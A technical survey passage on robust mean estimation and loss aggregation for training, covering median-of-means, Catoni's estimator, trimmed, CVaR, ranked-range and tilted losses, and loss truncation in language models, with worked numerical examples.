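$$|\hat\mu-\mu|<\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\log(1/\delta)}{n-2\log(1/\delta)}},$$

and no estimator can improve on the constant $\sqrt2$. The weakness is that $a$ depends on the variance, which designers rarely know and can badly underestimate when the tails are heavy. An upper bound on the variance will do, at the price of a looser guarantee. For cases without a good bound, Catoni has a procedure that selects $a$ from the data and comes near the optimal performance.

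### Median-of-means

Median-of-means does not need the variance. It has three steps:

1. Shuffle the $n$ penalties and split them into $k$ blocks of $m$ each.
2. Average the penalties within each block.
3. Take the median of the $k$ averages.

If the ten penalties above fall into the blocks {1, 4}, {2, 75}, {3, 5}, {1, 3} and {2, 4}, the block averages are 2.5, 38.5, 4, 2 and 3, and their median is 3. However large the outlier is, it distorts only the average of its own block.

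The proof of the guarantee rests on most blocks being good. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity strays far from its mean, a block's average is within $2\sigma/\sqrt m$ of $\mu$ with probability at least 3/4. Call such a block good. The median can be further from $\mu$ than that only if at least half of the blocks are bad, although on average no more than a quarter are. Since the blocks are independent, the probability of so many bad ones falls exponentially with their number, and Hoeffding's inequality puts it at no more than $e^{-k/8}$. Choosing $k=8\log(1/\delta)$ makes this probability equal to $\delta$. Each block then has $m=n/k$ penalties, and the error $2\sigma/\sqrt m$ becomes

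$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{32\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

### Comparing the guarantees

For the sample mean, Chebyshev's inequality gives an error of at most $\sigma\sqrt{1/(n\delta)}$. The important difference is that $1/\delta$ appears here without a logarithm. With $n=10{,}000$ and $\sigma=1$, the guarantees are:

| Probability of failure | Sample mean | Median-of-means | Catoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
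| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 0.00001 | 3.16 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

At 99% confidence ($\delta = 0.01$), median-of-means has a slightly worse guarantee than the plain average. Its guarantee becomes better only when $\delta$ falls below about 0.006, whatever the sample size and variance. Catoni's guarantee is better than both at these confidence levels, but it assumes that we know the standard deviation $\sigma$.

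Lerasle reproduces an example of Catoni's in which the sample mean's error is almost as large as its guarantee allows. A quantity is almost always zero, but with a probability of one in 100 million it is 10,000 or −10,000, each equally likely. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. About one in 10,000 samples of 10,000 values contains a non-zero value, and the average of that sample is off by 1, the largest error the table allows. Median-of-means with 74 blocks gives exactly 0 for that sample because a single value affects only one block.

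Few real distributions are so extreme, and on well-behaved data the plain average is the better choice. For Gaussian data it is optimal at every sample size and confidence level. A result of Minsker and Strawn, cited by Lugosi and Mendelson, implies that median-of-means has a standard error about 25% larger than the sample mean's on large samples, if the third moment is finite and the number of blocks grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$. The plain average also does well when the criterion is expected error instead of high confidence. *Phase Transitions in Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation under $\ell_p$ Norms* (2026) studies estimates of mean vectors, and for Euclidean distance its median-of-means method uses a single block, which makes it the sample mean.

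No estimator can guarantee an error of at most $\sigma\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ with probability greater than $1-\delta$ for every distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. The proof compares two distributions that are both almost always zero, but one occasionally takes a large positive value and the other an equally large negative value. If the rare value doesn't turn up in the sample, the data are the same in both cases even though the means differ, so any estimate must be wrong for at least one of them. The same problem arose earlier with the samples that missed all ten of the translator's slow inputs.

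Both robust estimators require the designer to choose $\delta$ in advance, because it sets Catoni's $a$ and the number of blocks. Lugosi and Mendelson show that this is unavoidable if we know only that the variance is finite, because no single estimator can then have such a guarantee at two very different confidence levels. If the third moment is also finite, a number of blocks proportional to $\sqrt n$ works for a wide range of $\delta$ at once.

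Median-of-means works even when the variance is infinite, as it is for a Pareto distribution with $\alpha\le2$, provided that $\mathbb{E}|X-\mu|^r$ is finite for some $r$ between 1 and 2. The error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-(r-1)/r}$, and no estimator can achieve a faster rate. With finite variance, halving the error takes four times as much data. With $r=1.5$ it takes eight times as much, and with $r=1.2$ it takes 64 times as much. For penalties whose largest 1% make up nearly half of the total, a reliable estimate of the mean may therefore be impossible with any realistic sample size.

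### From one average to many models

Training compares many averages, so each one may need to be estimated with 99.999% confidence. Suppose a designer picks the best of 1,000 models by their estimated mean losses and wants to be 99% sure that all 1,000 estimates are accurate. The simplest way to guarantee this is to let each estimate fail with probability 0.00001. With 10,000 examples and unit variance, the guaranteed error is then 3.16 for the sample mean and 0.19 for median-of-means. If every estimate is within 0.19 of the truth, the chosen model's true mean loss is at most 0.38 above the lowest of the 1,000.

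Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi (2015), in *Empirical Risk Minimization for Heavy-Tailed Losses*, develop this idea by replacing each model's average loss with Catoni's estimate of its mean and selecting the model with the lowest estimate. Their main assumption is that every model's loss has a variance below a known bound. For a finite set of models, the extra error from choosing among them grows only with the logarithm of their number. For an infinite set, such as all the possible weights of a network, the error depends on how varied the models' losses are, and its main term is comparable to the classical one for losses with a fixed upper limit. One of their two theorems also requires a limit on how much any two models' losses can differ on any input, which is restrictive when penalties are unbounded. The other relies on how far apart the models are on the observed data.

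They applied the method to regression and to k-means clustering, which sorts data points into groups around $k$ centres. In their simulations with heavy-tailed data, it performed significantly better than minimizing the ordinary average.

Brownlees and colleagues considered it hard to prove comparable bounds for minimizing the median-of-means estimate. A common strategy for infinite sets of models is to replace each model with a similar one from a finite list. *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means* (2025) uses this strategy but allows a poor match on a small fraction of the blocks, since the median is robust to errors in those blocks.

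Applying the Huber loss to each prediction error and averaging as usual takes less computation. This protects against extreme errors in the outputs, but *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (Lecué and Lerasle, 2017) points out that a single grossly wrong input can make it fail completely. In linear regression, an example's effect on the solution is its input multiplied by its capped error. The input is not capped, so one enormous input can still determine the result.

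### Tournaments

Lugosi and Mendelson (2016), in *Risk minimization by median-of-means tournaments*, compare models in pairs. In each match, they evaluate both models on the same blocks of data, and the model with the lower average loss on more than half of the blocks wins. The procedure selects a model that wins its matches, excluding those between models too similar for the result to be reliable.

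A match, which compares two models block by block, can favor a different model than separate median-of-means estimates do. Suppose model A has average losses of 1, 2 and 9 on three blocks, and model B has 0, 3 and 8. A has the lower median, 2 against 3, but B wins the match because its loss is lower on two of the three blocks. B also has the lower mean.

Suppose we fit a linear regression with $d$ parameters, where the inputs have slightly more than two finite moments and the noise has only a finite variance $\sigma^2$. Ordinary least squares has an error of order $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$ with some constant probability, but its guarantee worsens in proportion to $1/\delta$ as we reduce the allowed probability of failure $\delta$. The tournament achieves the same order of error with a probability of failure that shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. The result extends to almost any convex class of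 models, meaning one that contains every weighted average of its members.

The drawback is computation. With infinitely many possible models, nobody can run every match, and Lecué and Lerasle call building such estimators "totally impossible". *Optimal Linear Regression Without a Variance* (Tajdini, Scarlett and colleagues, November 2026) still describes tournaments as statistically optimal but not computationally efficient.

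Hsu and Sabato (2013), in *Loss Minimization and Parameter Estimation with Heavy Tails*, offer a more practical method. They fit a separate model on each block, then select one that is close to most of the others. For least squares, given enough data and finite fourth moments, the selected model's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible by a fraction of order $d\log(1/\delta)/n$. The method beat standard ones in some of their simulations, but they acknowledge that the large constants in their bounds limit the gains to cases that demand very high confidence. The comparison with the sample mean above also suggested this limit.

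### Descent on the median block

Lecué and Lerasle turned the tournament into something closer to ordinary training. They look for the model whose worst comparison with any other model is the least bad, and approach it by adjusting the two models in turn. Each step uses only the block on which the difference between the two models' losses is the median. In theory the result is as accurate as a tournament's. With only one block, the method becomes ordinary training. Their procedure for choosing the number of blocks from the data picks one or a number close to it when there are few outliers and the rest of the data have light tails.

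A simpler version, from Lecué, Lerasle and Mathieu (2018), in *Robust classification via MOM minimization*, needs no rival. Each training step does the following:

1. Shuffle the whole dataset and split it into $K$ blocks.
2. Compute the current model's average loss on each block.
3. Find the block with the median loss.
4. Take a gradient step using that block alone.

The shuffle is meant to keep the model from getting stuck in local minima, which tends to happen with fixed blocks. Training provably converges to the minimum of the median-of-means loss averaged over all shuffles, under several assumptions, including that this minimum is unique.

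Their accuracy guarantee assumes that the loss changes at most in proportion to changes in the model's output and that the outputs have a bounded second moment. It also requires more than four times as many blocks as outliers. Increasing the number of blocks $K$ makes it possible to tolerate more outliers, but one term of the error grows in proportion to $\sqrt{K/n}$. For the best predictions in practice, the recommended number of blocks is about twice the number of outliers.

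One test of median-of-means classifiers used a toy problem with two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class. A small, distant cluster of outliers carried the label of the cloud on the opposite side. The outliers ruined two standard linear classifiers, the perceptron and logistic regression, while the median-of-means versions resisted them. The outliers never appeared in the median block, so counting how often each point falls in that block can also detect outliers. On real datasets with heavy tails, the method performed about as well as the best of the alternatives.

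For linear models, a median-of-means step takes about as much computation as a step of gradient descent on the full dataset. For kernel logistic regression, where computation grows faster than the amount of data, the median-of-means version is quicker because it does the slow part on only one block. Large neural networks are harder because finding the median block requires the loss on every example, not just on a minibatch. Each minibatch could be divided into blocks instead, but the blocks would be very small, which makes median-of-means behave more like the median.

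Another approach is to keep the ordinary objective and estimate its gradient robustly. A gradient is a vector, and vectors have no standard median. One option is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the block averages. *Quantum Speedups for Stochastic Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) includes a non-quantum estimator of this type. It uses about $24\log(1/\delta)$ blocks and has the same error bound as two earlier estimators that required the size of the noise in advance.

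Proofs about such training methods usually treat the bias of the gradient estimate separately from its random fluctuations. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026) helps with the fluctuations by giving what appear to be the first exponential bounds on how far median-of-means rises above its expected value when the data have heavy tails. The bounds allow blocks of different sizes and data from different distributions.

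### Losses without finite variance

Most of these guarantees for choosing a model assume a finite variance. In *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance*, Fang, Li and Samorodnitsky (2023) extend the approach of Brownlees and colleagues to losses that have only a finite moment of order $r$ between 1 and 2. They adjust Catoni's $\psi$ to grow more slowly and again select the model with the lowest estimated mean loss. With a finite number of models, the error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-(r-1)/r}$, the same slower rate as for a single average.

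Minimizing such an estimate directly can take too much computation, so Fang and colleagues weight the examples instead. At each step, an example gets less weight the further its loss is from the current estimate of the mean, and the gradient is the weighted average of the per-example gradients. Standard deep-learning optimizers can use these weights. The computational overhead relative to ordinary gradient descent does not depend on the number of parameters, which is an advantage over methods that solve a separate equation for every coordinate of the gradient. In their experiments, the method outperformed alternatives that truncate each loss before averaging. Fang and colleagues argue that truncation makes training minimize something other than the mean loss.

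Tajdini and colleagues address linear regression when the noise has infinite variance. Their method starts with a rough fit that minimizes absolute errors, then refines it in rounds. Each round computes the current fit's errors, chooses a threshold using a separate part of the data, and sets every error above that threshold to zero. The remaining errors behave as if their variance were finite, so an existing robust regression method can use them to estimate the correction to the fit. With enough data, the final estimate converges at the best possible rate, and the user does not need to know $r$ or the scale of the noise.

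With $r=1.5$ and 1,000 parameters, the dependence on dimension falls from a factor of about 32 when each coordinate is handled separately to a factor of 10, ignoring constants and logarithms. But if the inputs are assumed only to have a finite fourth moment, the regression method that Tajdini and colleagues use is too slow to be practical. An efficient version requires stronger assumptions about the inputs.

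### Settings that reverse the preference

The example of the two reporters shows what these estimators can and cannot do about outlier domination. The human simulator has a penalty of 1 on all 10,000 inputs, so every estimator gives it a mean of 1. The direct translator's true mean is 1.4995, but the estimate depends on the settings:

| Estimator | Setting | Translator's estimate | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
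| Huber | $c=100$ | 0.60 | translator |
| Huber | $c=600$ | 1.10 | simulator |
| Catoni, $\delta=0.01$ | assumed variance 1 | 0.70 | translator |
| Catoni, $\delta=0.01$ | true variance, about 998 | 1.42 | simulator |
| Median-of-means | blocks of 100 | 0.50 | translator |
| Median-of-means | blocks of 1,000 | 1.50 | simulator |

The Catoni rows show that a wrong assumption can easily affect the comparison. Someone whose pilot sample contained none of the ten slow inputs would have no reason to suspect a variance of 998.

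For median-of-means, the figures assume many blocks of random draws. A block of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing no slow input, so the median block has an average of 0.5. A block of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and the median block then contains exactly one. The switch comes where the two possibilities are equally likely, at

$$0.999^m=\tfrac12,\qquad m\approx693.$$

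The result also depends on how the 10,000 inputs are randomly split into ten blocks of 1,000, and the simulator wins in about 85% of splits.

Lecué and colleagues describe median-of-means as a compromise between the unbiased but fragile mean and the robust but biased median. In this example, with blocks of 100, it behaves more like the median. If a designer trained the translator by descent on the median block at this block size, the ten slow inputs would never enter a gradient step, so training would not directly reduce their penalties.

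This is consistent with the theory. The translator's penalty has a standard deviation of about 32, so with 10,000 draws and 99% confidence, median-of-means guarantees only an error below 3.8. An estimate of 0.5 is well within that range, but the range is far too wide to compare true means that differ by 0.5. Reducing the guaranteed error to 0.5 takes about 590,000 draws in 37 blocks. Each block then contains around 16 slow inputs, nearly all the block averages are above 1, and the comparison favors the simulator.

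The extreme penalties are part of the true mean, so estimating that mean more accurately, as importance sampling also does, only makes it more certain that the simulator wins. A designer who thinks that ten inputs should not outweigh the other 9,990 has to change the objective.

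## Changing the objective: trimmed, quantile and tilted losses

The usual way to change the objective is to replace the mean with an aggregator that gives examples unequal weights in the gradient. For penalties $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the gradient becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(\theta)\,\nabla p_i(\theta).$$

The mean gives every example the same weight, $w_i = 1/n$. In the aggregators below, an example's weight depends on the size of its penalty relative to the others, so the weights change as training changes the penalties. Most of the research is about losses, with outliers that are mostly mislabelled examples, but the same formulas apply to penalties.

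### Trimmed loss

A trimmed loss is the average of the $k$ smallest of $n$ losses. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, describe minimizing it as a joint choice of the parameters $\theta$ and the set $S$ of examples to keep:

$$\min_\theta\;\min_{|S|=k}\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in S}\ell_i(\theta).$$

Every example in $S$ has weight $1/k$, and every other example has weight zero. If we trim the largest 0.1% of penalties in the example of the two reporters, the translator wins with an average of 0.5 against the simulator's 1. The translator also wins if we drop only six of its ten slow inputs. If we drop five, the two tie at 1, and if we drop four, the simulator wins.

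For squared errors, the method is called least trimmed squares and dates from 1984. Its breakdown point approaches one half on large datasets, as high as the median's. Finding the minimum is hard, even for linear regression. There are about $3\times10^{33}$ ways to drop ten examples out of 10,000, and the best parameters may be different for each.

Shen and Sanghavi therefore alternate between the two choices:

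1. Train a model on all the examples.
2. Compute every example's loss under the current model and keep the $k$ examples with the lowest losses.
3. Train on those examples alone, then go back to step 2.

If step 3 finds the best fit to the kept examples, the trimmed loss never rises from one round to the next. But the trimmed loss isn't convex, so it can have several local minima, and the procedure can stop at one that isn't the lowest. Suppose we want one number that is close to three of the five values 0, 1, 2, 5 and 8. The best choice is 1, which fits 0, 1 and 2 with a total squared error of 2. If the procedure starts from the mean of all five values, 3.2, it keeps the three closest values, which are 1, 2 and 5. Their mean is about 2.67, and the three values closest to that are again 1, 2 and 5, so the procedure stops with a total squared error of about 8.67.

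In neural networks, the method relies on the first selection being mostly right. Shen and Sanghavi found that early in training, networks were more accurate on clean examples than on bad ones in four settings with different kinds of bad data. A large network eventually fits the wrong labels too, which erases the difference, so for their harder image tests they stopped the first few rounds of training early. They also restarted from random parameters in each round so that a mistake was less likely to persist.

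They also proved a guarantee for linear regression in which some outputs are corrupted but the inputs are not. If enough of the data is clean and the method keeps less than the clean share, each round at least halves the distance to the true parameters, apart from an error due to noise that doesn't disappear with more data. When the data come from a mixture of several linear rules, the method can recover one of them, but it has to start closer to that rule than to the others.

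### Experiments with trimming

Shen and Sanghavi tested the method on images with deliberately wrong labels. They used a 5% sample of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. Random errors replaced a label with any other label. Systematic errors gave all the mislabelled images of a class the same wrong label, which is more misleading. The table shows accuracy in percent.

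| Dataset and type of error | Correct labels | Training on everything | Trimming | Training on correct labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, systematic | 60% | 62.0 | 81.0 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 70% | 73.6 | 88.2 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 90% | 86.1 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| MNIST, systematic | 60% | 66.7 | 85.0 | 92.4 |
| MNIST, random | 30% | 80.9 | 84.5 | 91.4 |
| MNIST, random | 90% | 92.5 | 92.4 | 93.2 |

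In these tests the method kept a share of the data five percentage points below the true share of correct labels. A designer with real data wouldn't know the true share, and a worse guess can lower accuracy. On MNIST with 30% correct labels, keeping 25% of the images gave the 84.5% accuracy in the table, but keeping 20% gave 80.4% and keeping 15% gave 68.0%, far below the 80.9% from training on everything. Shen and Sanghavi suggest choosing the share by cross-validation, which means testing several values on data held out from training.

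Trimming also worked against backdoor attacks, in which an attacker adds a few altered images to the training data so that a watermark triggers a chosen wrong answer. The attacker's images made up 5% of one class in CIFAR-10. After ordinary training, the watermark produced the attacker's answer in 96% to 98% of cases. When the method kept 98% of the data, this rate fell to between 0.1% and 1.3%, and accuracy on normal images barely changed. The defence performed poorly without early stopping.

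### Quantile loss and CVaR

A quantile loss takes a single value from the sorted list, such as the median or the 0.9 quantile. The gradient therefore depends only on the example at that position, and it jumps when another example moves there. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, note that quantile losses are generally neither smooth nor convex, which makes them hard to minimize on large problems. The translator's quantiles equal 0.5 up to the 0.999 level and 1,000 above it, so no choice of quantile gives the slow inputs a small weight.

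In finance a quantile of losses is called value at risk. It doesn't measure how bad the losses beyond it are, and conditional value at risk (CVaR) was designed to do so. CVaR is the average of the worst share $\alpha$ of the losses, and Li and colleagues give it in the form

$$\mathrm{CVaR}=\min_\gamma\left\{\gamma+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\ell_i-\gamma,\,0)\right\}.$$

The best $\gamma$ is the quantile where the worst share begins, and the sum adds up how far the losses in that share exceed it. For the translator's worst 5%, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and ten penalties exceed it by 999.5 each, so the CVaR is $0.5+9{,}995/500=20.49$, compared with 1 for the simulator.

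CVaR gives each of the worst $\alpha n$ examples weight $1/(\alpha n)$, or 20 times its weight in the mean when $\alpha = 0.05$. It is also the highest average an opponent could produce by reweighting the examples, if no weight can rise by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. CVaR is never lower than the mean, so the simulator wins for every $\alpha$.

The formula is convenient for training because gradient steps can adjust $\gamma$ along with the model parameters, which avoids sorting the whole dataset. CVaR is also convex in the parameters if every loss is. The main drawback is statistical, since only a few examples in each batch affect the gradient. With $\alpha=0.05$, about five examples in a batch of 100 do, and a single extreme one can supply nearly all of the gradient.

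### The average of a ranked range

Trimming removes the largest losses, while CVaR uses only the largest. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning by Minimizing the Sum of Ranked Range*, combine the two. They sort the losses from largest to smallest, drop the first $m$, and average the rest down to position $k$:

$$\frac{1}{k-m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{k}\ell_{[i]}(\theta),$$

where $\ell_{[i]}$ is the $i$-th largest loss. The examples inside the range share the weight equally. Setting $m=0$ gives CVaR over the worst $k$ examples, which machine-learning researchers call the average top-$k$ loss, and setting $k=n$ gives the trimmed loss.

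The purpose is to concentrate on difficult examples while excluding the outliers among them, which requires an accurate cut-off $m$. If $k=500$ and $m=10$, the translator wins with a value of 0.5. If $m=9$, the one remaining slow input raises its value to 2.54 and the simulator wins. With ordinary trimming, the translator could still win with four slow inputs left in, because their penalties were spread over nearly 10,000 examples instead of about 500.

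The sum over the range is the sum of the $k$ largest losses minus the sum of the $m$ largest. Both sums are convex if the individual losses are, but their difference usually is not. Hu and colleagues minimize it with a standard method for such differences. Each round replaces the second sum with a linear approximation at the current parameters, then minimizes the resulting convex function. The objective never increases between rounds, and the method often, but not always, reaches the global minimum.

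A small test by Hu and colleagues shows how one outlier can move a classifier's boundary. They generated 200 two-dimensional points in two classes, with an outlier in one class, and fitted a straight line to separate the classes. Minimizing the average or the maximum loss gave a poor line, partly because the points formed several clusters. Minimizing the average of the two largest losses also gave a poor line, probably because the outlier was usually one of the two. Dropping the largest loss and minimizing the second largest gave a better line.

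They then compared the aggregators on five standard datasets, with ten random splits of each. On the Monk dataset, the error rate of a linear classifier with logistic loss was 22.4% for the maximum, 20.5% for the average, 16.8% for the average top-$k$ loss and 12.7% for the ranked range. The ranked range's gains over the average top-$k$ loss were smaller on the other datasets. On the Australian dataset, the gain was 0.3 points, less than the variation between splits. The ranked range has one more setting to tune than the average top-$k$ loss, so some improvement is unsurprising.

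Raising $m$ first lowered the error rate and then increased it. Once the outliers were gone, a higher $m$ removed useful difficult examples and left only easy ones in the objective. *Sum of Ranked Range Loss for Supervised Learning* (Hu, Ying and colleagues, 2022) proposes choosing the settings with a clean validation set taken from the training data. This avoids guessing the share of outliers, but someone has to make sure the validation set is clean.

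### Tilted loss

The aggregators so far have sharp cut-offs. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, replace them with weights that change gradually. The tilted loss is

$$\tilde R(t;\theta)=\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{t\,\ell_i(\theta)}\right),$$

and the weight of example $i$ in its gradient is

$$w_i=\frac{e^{t\,\ell_i(\theta)}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,\ell_j(\theta)}}.$$

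As the tilt $t$ approaches zero, the tilted loss approaches the mean loss. A positive tilt gives more weight to examples with large losses, and the tilted loss approaches the maximum loss as $t$ goes to infinity. A negative tilt gives those examples less weight, and the tilted loss approaches the minimum loss as $t$ goes to negative infinity.

The simulator's penalties are all 1, so its tilted loss is 1 for every $t$. For the translator, $t=-1$ gives

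$$-\log\big(0.999\,e^{-0.5}+0.001\,e^{-1000}\big)\approx0.501,$$

and $t=+1$ gives about 993. The sign of the tilt therefore determines whether training ignores the ten slow inputs or concentrates on them. The table compares the aggregators, with the combined weight of the ten slow inputs in the translator's gradient. The simulator's value is 1 in every row.

| Aggregator | Setting | Weight of the slow inputs | Translator's value | Winner |
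|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | none | 0.1% | 1.4995 | simulator |
| Trimmed | drop the largest 0.1% | 0 | 0.5 | translator |
| Quantile | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | translator |
| CVaR | worst 5% | 2% | 20.49 | simulator |
| Ranked range | drop 10, average the next 490 | 0 | 0.5 | translator |
| Tilted | $t=-1$ | almost 0 | 0.501 | translator |
| Tilted | $t=+1$ | almost 100% | 993 | simulator |

A much weaker negative tilt is enough to reverse the preference. The two reporters tie at $t\approx-0.0016$, where a slow input still has about a fifth of the weight of an ordinary one. The effect of a given $t$ depends on the units of the penalty, so a designer who switches from seconds to milliseconds has to divide $t$ by 1,000 to keep the same ranking. Trimming needs no such adjustment because it drops examples by rank.

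For a small tilt $t$, the tilted loss is roughly the mean plus $t/2$ times the variance of the losses. So between two models with the same mean loss, a small positive tilt favours the one whose losses vary less. A small negative tilt does the opposite, which a designer may not have intended.

A positive tilt also has an interpretation in terms of the KL divergence. As Li and colleagues explain in their 2021 paper, it equals

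$$\max_q\left\{\sum_i q_i\,\ell_i-\frac{1}{t}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,u)\right\},$$

where $q$ is any set of weights that add up to 1 and $u$ gives every example the same weight. An imaginary opponent chooses the weights to make the loss as high as possible, but pays for moving away from equal weights. The larger $t$ is, the less this costs.

Heavy tails make positive tilts unstable. If the penalty $X$ is heavy-tailed, then by definition the expected value of $e^{tX}$ is infinite for every positive $t$, so the true tilted loss is infinite too. On a sample of $n$ examples, the tilted loss is finite but lies between the largest penalty minus $\log(n)/t$ and the largest penalty. For 10,000 examples and $t=1$, it is within about 9.2 of the largest penalty. The sample loss therefore keeps rising as larger samples contain larger penalties.

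Negative tilts avoid this problem when the losses can't fall below zero. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) extends the theory to unbounded losses, assuming only a finite moment of order $1+\varepsilon$ for some $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, which allows an infinite variance. For a version of training with a KL penalty, it shows that the expected gap between the tilted loss on the training data and on new data shrinks in proportion to $n^{-\varepsilon}$.

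### Training with a tilt

On a full dataset, a training step computes every loss, converts the losses into weights, and takes the weighted average of the gradients. The weights are harder to compute with minibatches because they depend on a sum over all the examples. Li and colleagues keep a running estimate of the tilted loss and use it to scale the weights in each batch. In their case studies, training took at most two to three times as long as with the ordinary average loss.

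When data arrive one example at a time, the tilted loss reduces to the ordinary loss for any $t$, because the logarithm cancels the exponential. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025) proposes a version for this case. In a toy regression with outliers, a positive tilt again made the fitted lines follow the examples with large losses, and varying $t$ moved the results smoothly between robustness and emphasis on the worst cases.

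Positive tilts preserve convexity, but training slows down as $t$ grows. For their minibatch method, Li and colleagues prove an error bound that contains the factor $e^{2t(F_{\max}-F_{\min})}$, where $F_{\max}$ and $F_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible losses. If the losses range from 0.5 to 1,000 and $t=1$, this factor is about $10^{868}$. The bound is then useless in practice, although actual training may do much better.

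Negative tilts can create false minima even when every individual loss is convex. Li and colleagues recommend starting from the solution for $t=0$ and lowering the tilt gradually. That solution is a better starting point than a random one, but if outliers have pulled it far away, lowering the tilt gradually may still lead to the wrong minimum, as it did with the five numbers above.

### Experiments with tilted losses

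In their 2020 paper, Li and colleagues tested a tilt of $-2$ on a regression task from drug discovery, where the model predicts the biological activity of chemical compounds. They replaced the correct answers for some training examples with random values. The table shows the root mean squared error on clean test data (lower is better).

| Training method | 20% corrupted | 40% corrupted | 80% corrupted |
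|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 1.87 | 2.83 | 4.74 |
| Huber loss | 1.16 | 1.78 | 4.74 |
| Consistent robust regression | 1.10 | 1.51 | 4.07 |
| Tilted loss | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.68 |
| Clean examples only | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.04 |

A strong negative tilt can still find the clean examples when four-fifths of the answers are wrong, because the wrong answers were random. A single rule fits the clean fifth closely, but none fits the rest. When Li and colleagues gave the corrupted data a structure of its own in a two-dimensional test with 80% noise, the tilted loss could fit the corrupted examples instead.

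On CIFAR-10 with 40% random labels, replacing the ordinary average loss with the tilted loss raised accuracy from 71.9% to 76.8%. With 80% random labels, accuracy rose from 28.4% to 45.5%, compared with 79.2% for training on the clean examples alone. With 20% random labels, a competing method that changes the individual losses was slightly better than the tilted loss.

A tilt can also apply to groups of examples. In another test, 100 simulated annotators labelled CIFAR-10, with 20 always right and 80 answering at random. Tilting the average loss of each annotator gave an accuracy of 82.5%, the same as removing the 80 bad annotators. An earlier method designed for this problem reached 77.7%. Grouping helps because a high average loss over hundreds of images is much stronger evidence of a bad annotator than a single high loss is of a wrong label.

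Two tilts used together can suppress some large losses and emphasize others. Li and colleagues took an HIV-1 dataset in which one class was 20 times as common as the other and shuffled 30% of the labels. They applied a tilt of $-2$ within each class, to reduce the effect of wrong labels, and a tilt of $+50$ between the classes, to protect the rare one. Accuracy on the rare class rose from 24.0% to 77.8%, and overall accuracy from 83.1% to 90.0%. The method requires knowing each example's class. An aggregator that uses only the losses has to treat a wrong label and a rare but valid example the same way if their losses are equal.

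### Truncated losses in language models

Language models usually learn by minimizing the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the training text. If that probability is close to zero, the loss is very large. Kang and Hashimoto (2020) argued in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* that this forces models to imitate bad examples. They checked 300 headlines from a news dataset by hand and found that 35% contained facts that weren't in the article. These headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others, and made up more than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40.

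Loss truncation is a trimmed loss adapted to minibatches. Training begins with the ordinary loss on all the data, because early losses are a poor guide to which examples are bad. The program then keeps a histogram of the last 10,000 losses, estimates the quantile above which a chosen share $c$ of them lies, and skips any example whose loss exceeds it. It uses the histogram because a batch of 100 would be too small to estimate an extreme quantile.

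The headline experiment used $c = 0.6$, so if the hand-checked sample was representative, truncation dropped at least a quarter of all the headlines even though the articles supported them. The quality score from human evaluation rose from 0.58 with ordinary training to 0.70 with truncation, while the diversity score fell from 0.98 to 0.88. Crowd workers also rated the factual accuracy of the truncated model's headlines at 3.79, compared with 3.63 for headlines written by people. But that result can't be attributed to truncation alone, because an additional filter kept only the most probable tenth of the model's outputs, which reduced the diversity score to 0.12.

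Kang and Hashimoto also proved a bound on how easily an ideal judge could distinguish the model's text from human text:

$$\mathrm{TV}^2\le\tfrac12\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,\hat p)+2c+c^2.$$

Here TV is the total variation distance (from 0 for indistinguishable texts to 1), $p_t$ is the distribution of the remaining training texts, and $\hat p$ is the model's distribution. The bound justifies dropping a small share of the data. It guarantees nothing for the main experiment, where $c=0.6$ and the last two terms alone add up to 1.56. The bound can be informative only if $c$ is below about 0.41.

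Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, describe the downside of truncation in terms of precision and recall. Precision is roughly the share of a model's outputs that are plausible, and recall is the share of real texts that the model could produce. They prove that minimizing the truncated loss amounts to maximizing precision at a fixed recall of $1-c$, because the loss doesn't penalize the model for failing to cover the dropped texts.

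Their experiments also include two losses that weight each token by a power of its probability $q$. Since the log loss is $-\log q$, a weight of $q^{-t}$ equals $e^{t\,\ell}$, the weight from a tilted loss before scaling. The table shows the results for Olmo-1B, a small open language model trained on stories, with the corresponding tilts added.

| Training loss | Tilt | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
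| Ordinary log loss | 0 | 81.4 | 8.9 |
| Truncation of the worst 25% | none | 85.5 | 8.9 |
| GOLD, weight $q^{0.5}$ | $-0.5$ | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| c-Div, weight $q^{-0.4}$ | $+0.4$ | 54.2 | 11.9 |

The negative tilt made nearly all outputs plausible but almost eliminated variety, and the positive tilt did the reverse. Truncation had a much milder effect, raising precision with no measured loss of recall. However, Verine and colleagues also did the opposite, training only on the less probable texts. This gave the same precision as truncation (85.5) and slightly higher recall (9.3), so the experiment is weak evidence for the predicted trade-off.

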